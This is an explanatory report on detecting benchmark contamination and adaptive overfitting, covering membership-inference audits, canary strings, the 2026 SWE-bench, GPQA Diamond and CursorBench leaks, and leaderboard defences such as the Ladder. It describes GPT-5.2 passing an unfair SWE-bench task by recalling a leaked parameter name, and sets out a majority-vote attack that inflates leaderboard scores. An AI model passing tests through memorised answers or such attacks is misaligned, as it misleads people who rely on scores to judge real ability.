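Auditors can see only the output text of most commercial models. In a completion probe, the auditor gives the model the beginning of a test item and checks whether it continues with the exact original wording. OpenAI probed models for SWE-bench answers in a similar way, as the next section describes. A long, distinctive match is strong evidence that the item was in the training data, because it is very unlikely to occur by chance. But models rarely reproduce text that appeared only once or twice in training, so a failed probe is only weak evidence that the item was absent.

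Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted the idea behind CoDeC to this situation. Their audit works in four steps:

1. The auditor picks a text from the dataset and finds the three others most similar to it.
2. The auditor chooses 16 positions in the text, from passages that share wording with those three.
3. At each position, the auditor asks the model for the next token twice, once with extracts from the similar texts in front and once without.
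4. The auditor counts the positions where the extracts turned a wrong prediction into a right one, and those where they did the reverse. The score is the share of these changes that were for the worse.

In one training text, the extracts helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, giving a score of 85%, the share of affected positions where they hurt. In an unseen text, they helped at 10 and hurt at 1, for a score of 9%. Auditing 100 texts takes up to 3,200 requests. Across 11 open models, this method separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.95, almost as well as CoDeC did with full access to the probabilities. A completion probe had an AUC of 0.73.

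The method failed on the commercial models it was meant for. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that the models had very probably seen scored much like material from 2026. Lau and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' ability, because the extracts can change few predictions when a model already predicts most of a text correctly. The method also requires the auditor to write the start of the model's reply, a feature that some companies have withdrawn.

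### How reliable the methods are in practice

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two other methods on models whose training data is at least partly known. LLM Dataset Inference combines several membership scores, which estimate whether a text was in the training data, and tests whether a suspect dataset scores higher than a comparison set that the model was not trained on. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same with a comparison set written by another model. Across 25 models, the three methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

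| Method | Small samples of pretraining text | Parts of benchmarks, OLMo 2 | Medical and Polish models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not tested |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 |

Some of these totals make a method look better than it is. CoDeC flagged every sample in the first column and was right half the time, because half the samples had been in the training data. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 13 of 15 right in the second column by answering "no" 14 times, when "no" was usually correct.

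LLM Dataset Inference worked well when it had a good comparison set. With benchmarks, the natural choice is to compare the questions published for training with those published for testing. With that comparison, the method wrongly indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest this happened because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty or style.

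Looking inside the model has not solved the problem either. *Excess Separability* (2026) examined a method that searches for traces of contamination in a model's internal activations. The method gave unreliable results and did not confirm contamination in any of the models tested.

#### Reinforcement learning weakens the signal

Most leading models now go through extensive reinforcement learning, which can make detection harder. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers first trained models on benchmark questions with worked answers. This raised the models' scores and left traces that some methods could detect. After up to 156 steps of reinforcement learning, every detection method became less accurate on every benchmark, and forgetting did not explain the drop. The researchers expect the longer training of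 real reasoning models to reduce all these methods to near guesswork.

Other evidence is less bleak. Lau and colleagues found that detection accuracy after post-training was unchanged or better for all but one of the models they tested. But these models had learned mostly from examples and human preferences, not from long reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The test data had also leaked into pretraining, whereas in the reasoning experiments it leaked into post-training.

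### Can membership inference prove anything?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that weak methods are not the only obstacle to proving that a model trained on a text. An accuser has to show that the evidence would be unlikely if the model had not trained on the text, which requires knowing the test's false-positive rate. Measuring that rate directly means training the same model again without the text. Outsiders don't have the data or the training recipe, and could rarely afford to retrain the model if they did.

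The usual substitute is a set of texts that the model is known not to have seen, but these tend to differ from the suspect text in other ways. Newer texts mention newer events, and unpublished drafts are less polished than the final version. Publishing a text also changes what else is on the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on the web but not on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because many other pages mention Harry Potter.

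The best reply comes from an experiment that included the missing comparison. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They then compared the resulting model with the developers' own version, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions.

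For single documents, the result supports Zhang and colleagues. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the main method caught only 3.8% of documents the model had seen once. If 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions had leaked, an auditor working at those rates would flag about 4 of them along with 9 of the 900 clean ones, so most of the flags would be wrong. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes directly controlling the share of flagged items that are false identifications. Refinements to the main method raised its catch rate to as much as 31.4%, but they required a separate threshold for each type of document.

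With only 13 pairs, Banaei and colleagues could detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Without an exact twin of the model, they needed 14 pairs using a version trained on the same data in a different order, or 87 using an earlier checkpoint. After post-training, which included two rounds of reinforcement learning, 89% of the average effect remained.

So a tester can show that a model trained on a collection if they have a closely related model and similar documents held back at random. Outsiders usually have neither for closed commercial models. In the same experiment, methods that used no second model had AUCs within 0.07 of the 0.5 expected from guessing. Benchmark questions are also much shorter than most of the documents in this study, so each would probably provide less evidence.

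Benchmark makers could supply half of what is missing by writing twice as many questions as they need, publishing a random half and keeping the rest for audits. Published questions might still influence other web pages, as in the Harry Potter example. That matters a great deal in a copyright case but less for a benchmark, because a score is suspect whether the model read the question or a page discussing its answer.

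### What canary strings add

A canary string is a unique marker that the makers of a benchmark place in its files. Developers can search their training data for the marker and remove any document that contains it. Auditors can check whether a model has learned the marker.

Zhang and colleagues show that this check can have a known false-positive rate. The maker draws the string at random from a large set and keeps a record of the set. Later, the auditor measures how probable the model finds each string and ranks them. Only k strings can be in the top k, so if the model never saw the real one, the chance of finding it there is

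false-positive rate ≤ k / (number of possible strings)

With 1,000 possible strings, the real one will land in the top 10 by luck at most 1% of the time. This works for the same reason as the question-order test. The maker chose at random before training, so the options not chosen provide the comparison set.

The guarantee fails if the string spreads separately from the benchmark, for instance because people quote it in articles about contamination. A meaningless random string is less likely to spread, but the model may not learn it from a few copies. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* proposes natural-looking markers designed to be easy to memorise. To keep the guarantee, the benchmark's maker would have to choose at random among equally memorable markers.

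Canaries also don't help with older benchmarks that lack them, because makers have to include them from the start. They mark the file rather than the questions, so a question copied into a forum post doesn't carry the marker. A developer can remove every document with the canary and still train on such copies, and the model would then pass the canary test.

### From detection to the score

Finding contamination does not show how much it raised the score. Detection methods measure how familiar a text is to the model, while a benchmark counts right answers. In Oren and colleagues' experiment, ten copies of one test set in the training data gave a p-value of about 1 in 50 billion. Yet in the MATH experiment described in the previous section, which used different models and tests, about ten copies left scores close to the baseline. A tiny p-value lets the auditor be confident that there was some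 exposure, but the effect on the score may still be small.

An auditor also cannot always correct the score by removing the suspect questions, as the previous section explained. *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Zhe and Sakuma, 2026) instead proposes adjusting the model's inputs to suppress memorised answers, but this method needs a less contaminated model as a guide.

Such corrections are hard to check because errors on individual questions can cancel out, as Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*. If a correction leaves the model's chance of success 20 points too high on half the questions and makes it 20 points too low on the other half, the average is exactly right even though the estimate for every question is wrong. That might be enough for someone who wants only the overall score, but it is no reason to expect the correction to work on another model,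 where the errors may not balance.

A negative result doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated either. The leak may have been too small to detect, as with the single copies in Oren and colleagues' experiment, the model may have trained on reworded questions, or reinforcement learning may have hidden the traces. A negative result is most useful when the auditor can say what the test would have caught. Oren and colleagues, for example, concluded that the public models were unlikely to have seen most of the test sets more than 2 to 10 times, counting only exact copies.

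### What a lab can check

A lab can answer many of these questions directly. It can search its training data, including the post-training examples that outsiders almost never see, and compare texts by meaning as well as wording. It can compare the model before and after training on a suspect dataset. It can also repeat part of the training without the leaked questions and measure the change in score, which no outside test can do. Repeating training is expensive for a large model, but a lab could repeat only a late stage, as Banaei and colleagues did.

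Labs can also catch contamination early in training. Zawalski and colleagues tracked CoDeC scores through the training of OLMo 7B and found that the scores for training data and unseen data had separated after about 2% of the run. A developer who saw a benchmark's CoDeC score climb at that point could still remove the leaked data and restart training.

Outsiders then have to trust the lab's account of what it found. Oren and colleagues note that filters can have bugs, that labs check only some benchmarks, and that some releases come with no contamination study. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that openness about training data is still the most reliable basis for trusting a benchmark result. Openness lets outsiders repeat the search, which is how the copies of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's training data were found.

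## Three leaks documented in 2026: SWE-bench, GPQA Diamond and CursorBench

In 2026, AI developers acknowledged that material from three benchmarks had entered training data. OpenAI found that its own and other companies' models could recall answers from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had helped to make. A German consortium had trained a model on rephrased science questions from GPQA Diamond. The coding company Cursor had let its own code, on which it bases CursorBench, into a model's training data.

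### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. Their solution consists of a code change, which becomes the reference fix, and tests to check it.

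The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the reference fix or the tests. After the model edits the code, the harness runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second group already passes on the old code and is rerun to check that the model has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

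The developers wrote these tests to check their own change, so the tests can reject other good solutions. One task is based on an issue in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, which describes the library ignoring a setting called `copy`. The developers decided to phase the setting out, and their test checks for a warning whose exact wording they agreed on in a discussion the model isn't given. A model that makes the setting work, which seems to be the fix requested in the issue, will fail the test.

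In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three per task, and discarded the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer saw a serious problem. OpenAI and SWE-bench's makers then released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original, partly because many impossible tasks had been removed. OpenAI also warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

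### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model launches, but progress on it slowed. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* on 23 February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the code that the issue didn't specify. In another 26, the tests checked for functions that weren't requested in the issue. The other seven had various faults.

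For example, the tests for one task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't include that name, so a correct solution that uses another name crashes the tests. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three issues that the developers fixed at once, but the task description covers only one of them.

OpenAI also looked for leaked answers by having GPT-5 question three models about every task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the reference fix and let it change its approach over 15 turns. A second model rated how much detail about the task each reply contained, and another check ensured that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

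All three models reproduced parts of a reference fix or the exact text of a task. GPT-5.2 was given a task's ID and a fragment of the issue, and wrote the exact condition that the fix added to Django, a framework for building websites. Gemini was given only another task's ID and reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including a new rule for valid usernames. Claude's example is weaker evidence of a leaked answer, because Claude quoted lines that the reference fix deletes, and a model attempting the task would see those lines in the code it receives.

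OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall, so the audit cannot show which company's model had the most exposure. It also does not show that the models trained on the benchmark's own files. They could have seen the fixes in the public code of Django and the other projects, which many AI developers use for training.

### How a leaked detail gets past an unfair test

The tests for one Django task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. A programmer could add the feature correctly, give the parameter another name, and fail the tests.

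GPT-5.2 passed. Its written reasoning mentioned a Django parameter called `edit_only`, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did add the parameter in 4.1, and OpenAI takes this as evidence that the model had learned Django's release notes. The model still had to write working code, but skill alone could not have supplied the parameter's name, which came from its training data.

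A leaked answer makes little difference on a fair task that a strong model would solve anyway, but on an unfair task, remembering a single name can turn almost certain failure into a pass. The problem gets worse as models improve, because once two models can both solve every sound task, any difference between their scores must come from the flawed tasks, where exposure and lucky guesses decide the result. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting scores on it.

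### What 82 flawed tasks and 31 passes mean for a score

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On a 500-task benchmark, those tasks account for 6.2 points, while the best score had risen by slightly less, 6 points, in six months. Those 6.2 points are also about three times the standard error of an 80% score.

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass them fairly and the other 418 were sound, a model with no leaked knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The best score, 80.9%, was already close to that limit.

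It is hard to correct a score for both flawed tasks and leaks. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones. Taking away those 31 passes leaves 369 out of 500, or 73.8%, which is about 6 points lower. But that score still counts the model's failures on the other 51 flawed tasks. Removing all 82 from the benchmark leaves 369 passes out of 418, or 88.3%, about 8 points above the original score. This is a better estimate of how often the model solves a fair task, but it still includes any help from leaks on the remaining 418.

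That help is hard to detect, because a pass on a fair task looks the same whether or not the model remembered the fix. The number of passes that depended on leaks could therefore be higher than 31. It could also be lower, because a model might guess a name like `get_annotation`, as OpenAI acknowledges, and GPT-5.2 may have found some of the missing details by studying the surrounding code. OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one of the 31 cases, `edit_only`.

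It would also be wrong to apply the 59.4% to all 500 tasks. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 often failed them, and tests that reject correct solutions are one reason for failure. The other 362 tasks probably have fewer flaws of that kind, but they could still have tests that are too easy to pass, which an audit of failures would miss.

Ganhotra argues that no coding leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail that includes audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. For SWE-bench Verified, a score on the cleaner subset of 418 tasks would show how much of a model's lead came from the flawed tasks.

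### SWE-bench Pro: a score of 80% with 70% of the tasks sound

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. These tasks also come from the history of real software projects, some of them private, but the scores discussed here come from 731 public tasks. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, though much less, and no model had reproduced a complete reference fix.

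The recommendation lasted less than five months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It announced this on 9 July 2026, according to *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina.

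In the audit, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined each one in its software environment, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken. Some tests were too strict, and some instructions left out requirements or misled models. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

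If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model could still score 80%, partly because lenient tests raise scores instead of lowering them. The agents' review flagged lenient tests in 4.1% of the tasks, and the engineers flagged them in 9.4%. The table shows how much of the result this explains.

| Public SWE-bench Pro tasks | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 731 | 731 |
| Classed as broken | 200 | 249 |
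| Not classed as broken | 531 | 482 |
| Broken, with tests that are too lenient | 30 | 69 |
| Passes at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Passes that neither group can account for | 26 | 36 |

Even a model that passed every sound task and every task with lenient tests would need another 26 to 36 passes to reach 80.3%. If the reviewers judged the tasks correctly, those passes must come from tasks with strict tests or poor instructions. Real models fail some sound tasks, so the true number of such passes is probably higher.

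This doesn't prove that the answers had leaked. A model could solve a broken task without having seen the answer, because a strict test accepts any solution that happens to match its requirements, and the model may infer the expected form from nearby code. The reviewers may also have called some usable tasks broken. Leaked answers remain a possible explanation, but OpenAI did not report any new contamination checks in its second audit.

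The timing of OpenAI's publication made some people suspicious. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI had launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and Sina quoted a jibe that OpenAI was a sore loser changing the exam paper after Grok had overtaken it on the benchmark. OpenAI could hardly have organised 1,430 reviews (five for each of 286 tasks) overnight, though it could have chosen when to publish. Grok 4.5 was also not the leader, as handyai, in *Model Drop*, put it at 64.7%, well behind Anthropic's Fable 5 at 80.4%.

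### GPQA Diamond: ten passes through rephrased questions

Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes the benchmark as a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions belong to a larger benchmark, *GPQA*, whose makers tried to limit leaks by requiring users to agree not to reveal its questions online in plain text or images.

In July 2026, a consortium of German research institutes and companies released Soofi S, a German and English model with about 30 billion parameters, and documented its training data in unusual detail. Soon afterwards, people who looked through one of the published datasets found rephrased GPQA questions, including the Diamond set. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed the finding in a revised version of their report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

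The dataset, called QA-base, was supposed to contain rephrased training questions from 25 benchmarks in both languages. This was deliberate benchmark-specific training, and the developers point to similar material in the data for other models. However, QA-base also included test questions by mistake. Benchmarks often come in separate parts labelled "train" and "test", and the program that assembled QA-base selected parts by label. GPQA has only one part, its test questions, which the hosting site Hugging Face had labelled "train" by default.

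The developers used QA-base in the second phase of pretraining, which focused on their best data. They planned ten passes, or epochs, through QA-base, totalling about 3.3 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the phase's data. The GPQA questions were only part of that. The model trained on these questions in English and in machine-translated German.

During this phase, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or 22 more correct answers. Droste and colleagues saw no sudden jump when the leaked questions entered training. Scores also rose by 9 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and by 18.3 points on HumanEval at the same time. The developers conclude that a small amount of rephrased test material inflates a score slowly, in a way that looks just like real improvement.

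The same figures would fit a leak that had almost no effect. If the model had learned nothing else in this phase, it would have had to recall the answers to about one in six questions to gain 11 points. But it was also training on trillions of tokens of science, mathematics and other text, which could account for some or all of the gain. A jump is also hard to detect on a small test, since the standard error of a score of 43.4% on 198 questions is about 3.5 points. Repeating this phase without the leaked questions would separate the two effects, but the phase made up about a quarter of a training run that took 253,000 processor-hours, and the developers did not report repeating it.

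They checked the rest of QA-base and found that the program had made the same mistake with three other benchmarks. They removed all four from the dataset, withdrew their GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for every model in their comparison. They also addressed the cause by replacing the selection by label with a list of approved training sets.

Another new safeguard searches the final training data for runs of words shared with the test questions. This is less convincing, because it would probably have missed many of the rephrased GPQA questions. Anyone who had already trained a model on the first release of QA-base may have the same leak.

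The leak provides little information about the leading models, which were already scoring near the maximum on the benchmark. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of 95.45% on 1 September 2026, and the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

### CursorBench: a company's code and its own test

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. It compares models on CursorBench, which Epoch AI describes as an internal set of tasks from real sessions in the editor. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that Cursor finds these tasks with a tool that traces finished code back to the request an engineer made to an AI agent. Many of the tasks therefore have a known solution in Cursor's own code.

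Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, which had by then acquired Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The same company therefore owned both CursorBench and one of the models tested on it. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor discloses that the training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase. It says this gives the model an advantage on CursorBench, but that "the exact impact is unclear".

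The size of the advantage depends partly on when Cursor made the copy. With a copy that predates a task, the model would have seen the code it had to change, along with the project's names and conventions, while a later copy could contain the finished solution, just as Django's current code contains `edit_only`. Cursor did not say which tasks the copy predates, and it did not publish a score for a version of the model trained without the code.

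Cursor left CursorBench out of the results on that launch page and removed the code from the training data for future models. But a caption on another Cursor launch page lists CursorBench among Grok 4.5's results, while the leaderboard for CursorBench 3.2 repeats the warning about the model's advantage. CursorBench 4.0 later introduced new and longer problems. These remove the benefit of remembering old solutions, but a model trained on the codebase may still navigate it more easily.

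### Accident, carelessness or intent

The SWE-bench leak could have happened without anyone making a mistake. Models learn to program from public code, and a developer who excluded Django to protect a benchmark would probably end up with a model that was worse at using Django. But the leak was foreseeable. OpenAI warned of it when it released SWE-bench Verified, then used the benchmark for another 18 months.

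The German case was careless, and Droste and colleagues accept that checking the label was their responsibility. But there is good evidence that the leak was not deliberate. The faulty rule also let in three benchmarks on which the developers never reported scores, which would have been pointless if they were trying to cheat. The developers also published the dataset in which other people found the questions.

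Cursor's case is harder to judge. The company knew that its benchmark came from its own codebase, so excluding that code from the training data was an obvious precaution. It calls the inclusion an accident, and its decision to disclose the problem and leave the result off its main launch page supports that account. But outsiders cannot inspect the data to check how the code was included.

A developer's intent matters when deciding whether to trust its next result, but it doesn't change the current result. A model that has memorised an answer gets the same benefit whether someone put the answer in the training data on purpose or a program misread a label.

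Open data did the most to help people discover the leaks. The German developers had watched their model's scores throughout training without noticing the leak, and outsiders found it by reading the dataset. OpenAI could infer a leak of SWE-bench Verified from the models' answers because the tasks and fixes were public. CursorBench's tasks are internal and Grok 4.5's training data is closed, so outsiders learned of that leak only because Cursor disclosed it.

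## Repeated scoring on one test without seeing its questions

Repeated use of the same test can cause adaptive overfitting even if none of its questions are in the training data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) defines the size of adaptive overfitting as the gap between a model's score on the test and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of questions from the same source.

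Repeated scoring can reveal a test's answers to someone who has never seen the questions. For example, a contestant in a yes/no quiz submits 500 guesses and learns only the total number correct. The contestant then changes the first guess and resubmits. If the total rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the contestant can work out the whole answer key in about 500 submissions.

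AI labs don't work like this. But keeping the best-scoring of several versions, or using one model's scores to shape the next, also fits a model to the test's particular questions, though much more weakly.

### Keeping the luckiest of several models

Suppose a lab trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%. On a benchmark of 500 questions the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the 20 scores will scatter around 80%. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, or 3.3 points here. The lab can therefore expect its highest-scoring version to get about 83.3%, although that version is no better than the other 19. Meta's private variants on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which the next section covers, raise the same problem.

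Each additional version tried inflates the best score further, but by less than the one before. The expected excess is 2.1 points for 5 versions, 4.5 for 100 and 5.8 for 1,000. A longer test greatly reduces this excess. With as many questions as MMLU, the best of 20 versions would be only about 0.6 points too high.

These figures assume that the versions' errors are independent, but all 20 versions answer the same questions. If the test happens to contain a lot of easy questions, all 20 scores rise together and no version gains on the others. Only luck that differs between versions affects which one comes top. If ρ is the correlation between two versions' results, the expected excess for the best of 20 is roughly

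excess ≈ 1.87 × SE × √(1 − ρ)

Real models make very similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have agreed on 62%. That implies a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' errors, which would cut the excess in the example from 3.3 points to 2.1. One lab's versions of a single model may be even more alike.

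The versions will usually differ in ability too, so picking the top scorer tends to give the lab a better model, but the lab will overstate how much better it is. Suppose the versions' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the same as the chance error, and the errors are independent. The top scorer will then be about 4.7 points above the average score. Half of that lead will be real and half will be due to chance.

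*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined how often automated searches over hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, result in overtuning. Overtuning happens when a search selects settings that look better only on the data used for tuning. About 60% of the searches showed none, though neural networks were more prone to it than most of the other methods. The searches involved conventional machine learning models, so the rate for language models could be quite different.

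### Steering the next model by the last one's score

A release feedback loop might start when a lab's new model trails a rival by four points on a science benchmark. For its next model, the lab adds scientific text to the pretraining data and, in post-training, gives more weight to rewards for solving science problems. It saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and releases the one with the best benchmark results. It publishes the new scores, its rivals respond, and the cycle starts again.

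Some developers report using benchmark scores to choose their training data. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) describes training a separate model for each configuration, testing every model on a set of benchmarks and ranking the configurations by their average place. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers instead scored pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and, by default, kept the top 10% of the text. Because this method uses the examples themselves, it is closer to training for specific benchmarks than to choosing data in response to scores.

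Labs can legitimately learn much from a benchmark score. A low science score, for example, is evidence that a model is weak at science, and training on more scientific text is a sensible response. Overfitting occurs when a lab responds to the part of the score that depends on which questions happen to be in the test. One data filter might beat another by half a point because it let through more pages on a few topics that the benchmark asks about. Choosing a filter on that basis does little harm once, but a lab makes many such choices, and each new model can inherit the small advantages of the last.

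Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how far such advantages can add up. In their experiment, each record had 10,000 random numbers and a random label of +1 or −1, so no method could predict new labels with more than 50% accuracy. They put 10,000 records in a training set and another 10,000 in a held-out test.

The imaginary analyst looked for columns of numbers that correlated with the labels in the training set, and kept a column only if its correlation in the held-out test had the same direction and at least a minimum size. The 500 kept columns with the strongest training correlations then voted on each label. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out test. Every check against the held-out data favoured columns that matched its labels by luck, even though such checks look like good practice. The vote then combined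 500 of these chance matches into one score.

### Guessing an answer key by majority vote

A contestant can do much the same with nothing but total scores, as Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder*. They had in mind Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Contestants there submit predicted labels for a test and see their scores on a public leaderboard. When every label is 0 or 1, the attack works like this:

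1. The contestant submits k sheets of random answers.
2. The contestant keeps the sheets that scored 50% or more.
3. For each question, the contestant's final answer is the one that most of the kept sheets gave.

A random answer sheet that scored 51% is almost worthless by itself, but a vote among hundreds of such sheets combines their slight advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of random sheets submitted and n is the number of questions. Submitting the best single sheet gains an amount proportional to √(log(k)/n), which grows far more slowly with k.

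For a test of 4,000 questions, the size that Blum and Hardt used in their experiment, a rough calculation gives these scores:

| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51.5% | 51.6% | 50% |
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% | 50% |

Combining the feedback from 1,000 submissions raises the score more than four times as much as picking the highest-scoring one, though with only 20 submissions the choice of method hardly matters. In Blum and Hardt's experiment, the final answer sheet did no better than chance on another 8,000 labels that didn't count towards the leaderboard.

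### Leaderboards that reveal less

One defence is to put a program between the developer and the test. Dwork and colleagues designed one called Thresholdout, which compares a model's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the held-out test. If the two differ by less than a threshold, for instance 4 points with a little random noise added, it returns the training accuracy, so the developer learns only that the two figures are close. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out accuracy with some noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times, after which it stops answering altogether.

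This prevented the overfitting in the experiment with random data. In theory, the number of questions an analyst can ask grows exponentially with the size of the held-out test, as long as few of the answers reveal overfitting. Dwork and colleagues explain why short replies are safer. If the replies so far total b bits, they could have led the analyst to at most 2^b different analyses. The chance of being misled is then at most 2^b times what it would be for an analysis fixed in advance.

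Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits a public leaderboard, which only has to show the best score so far. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as one percentage point.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser scores it privately.
3. If it beats the published best by more than η, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, the organiser shows the old best again.

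With a step of one point, the published best score can change only about 100 times, however many submissions come in. Contestants who don't set a new record all get the same reply, and learn only that their submission did not clearly beat the current one. The majority vote attack relies on telling a 51% answer sheet from a 49% one, and the Ladder hides that difference unless one of them sets a new record, which soon becomes rare.

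Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the error in the published best is very likely to be at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

whatever strategy the contestant uses. A small step makes the leaderboard more precise but allows more updates, and the cube root comes from balancing the two. On a 4,000-question test, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions raises this bound by about 13%, whereas the error that the voting attack can cause on an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold.

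Another version of the Ladder sets the step automatically, using the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Rerunning a Kaggle photo competition with this version, using 1,785 real submissions, barely changed the rankings. The Ladder would therefore have done little harm to that competition, although there had been little overfitting for it to prevent.

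The protection weakens if one contestant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A more basic problem is that most language model benchmarks are public files, so a lab can score its models on them privately as often as it likes, with no organiser to limit the feedback.

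### The rebuilt ImageNet test and the Kaggle record

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures for almost a decade. If adaptive overfitting were a serious danger in ordinary research, it should have shown up there. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test of 10,000 images (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took photos from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave paid online workers the same labelling instructions.

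Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 points. AlexNet, the model that had started the deep learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models hardly changed. A straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that led by 10 points on the old test therefore led by about 11 on the new one. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. If years of tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, since their developers had the longest record of earlier scores to learn from. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images, where a 10-point lead on the old test became a lead of about 17 points on the new one.

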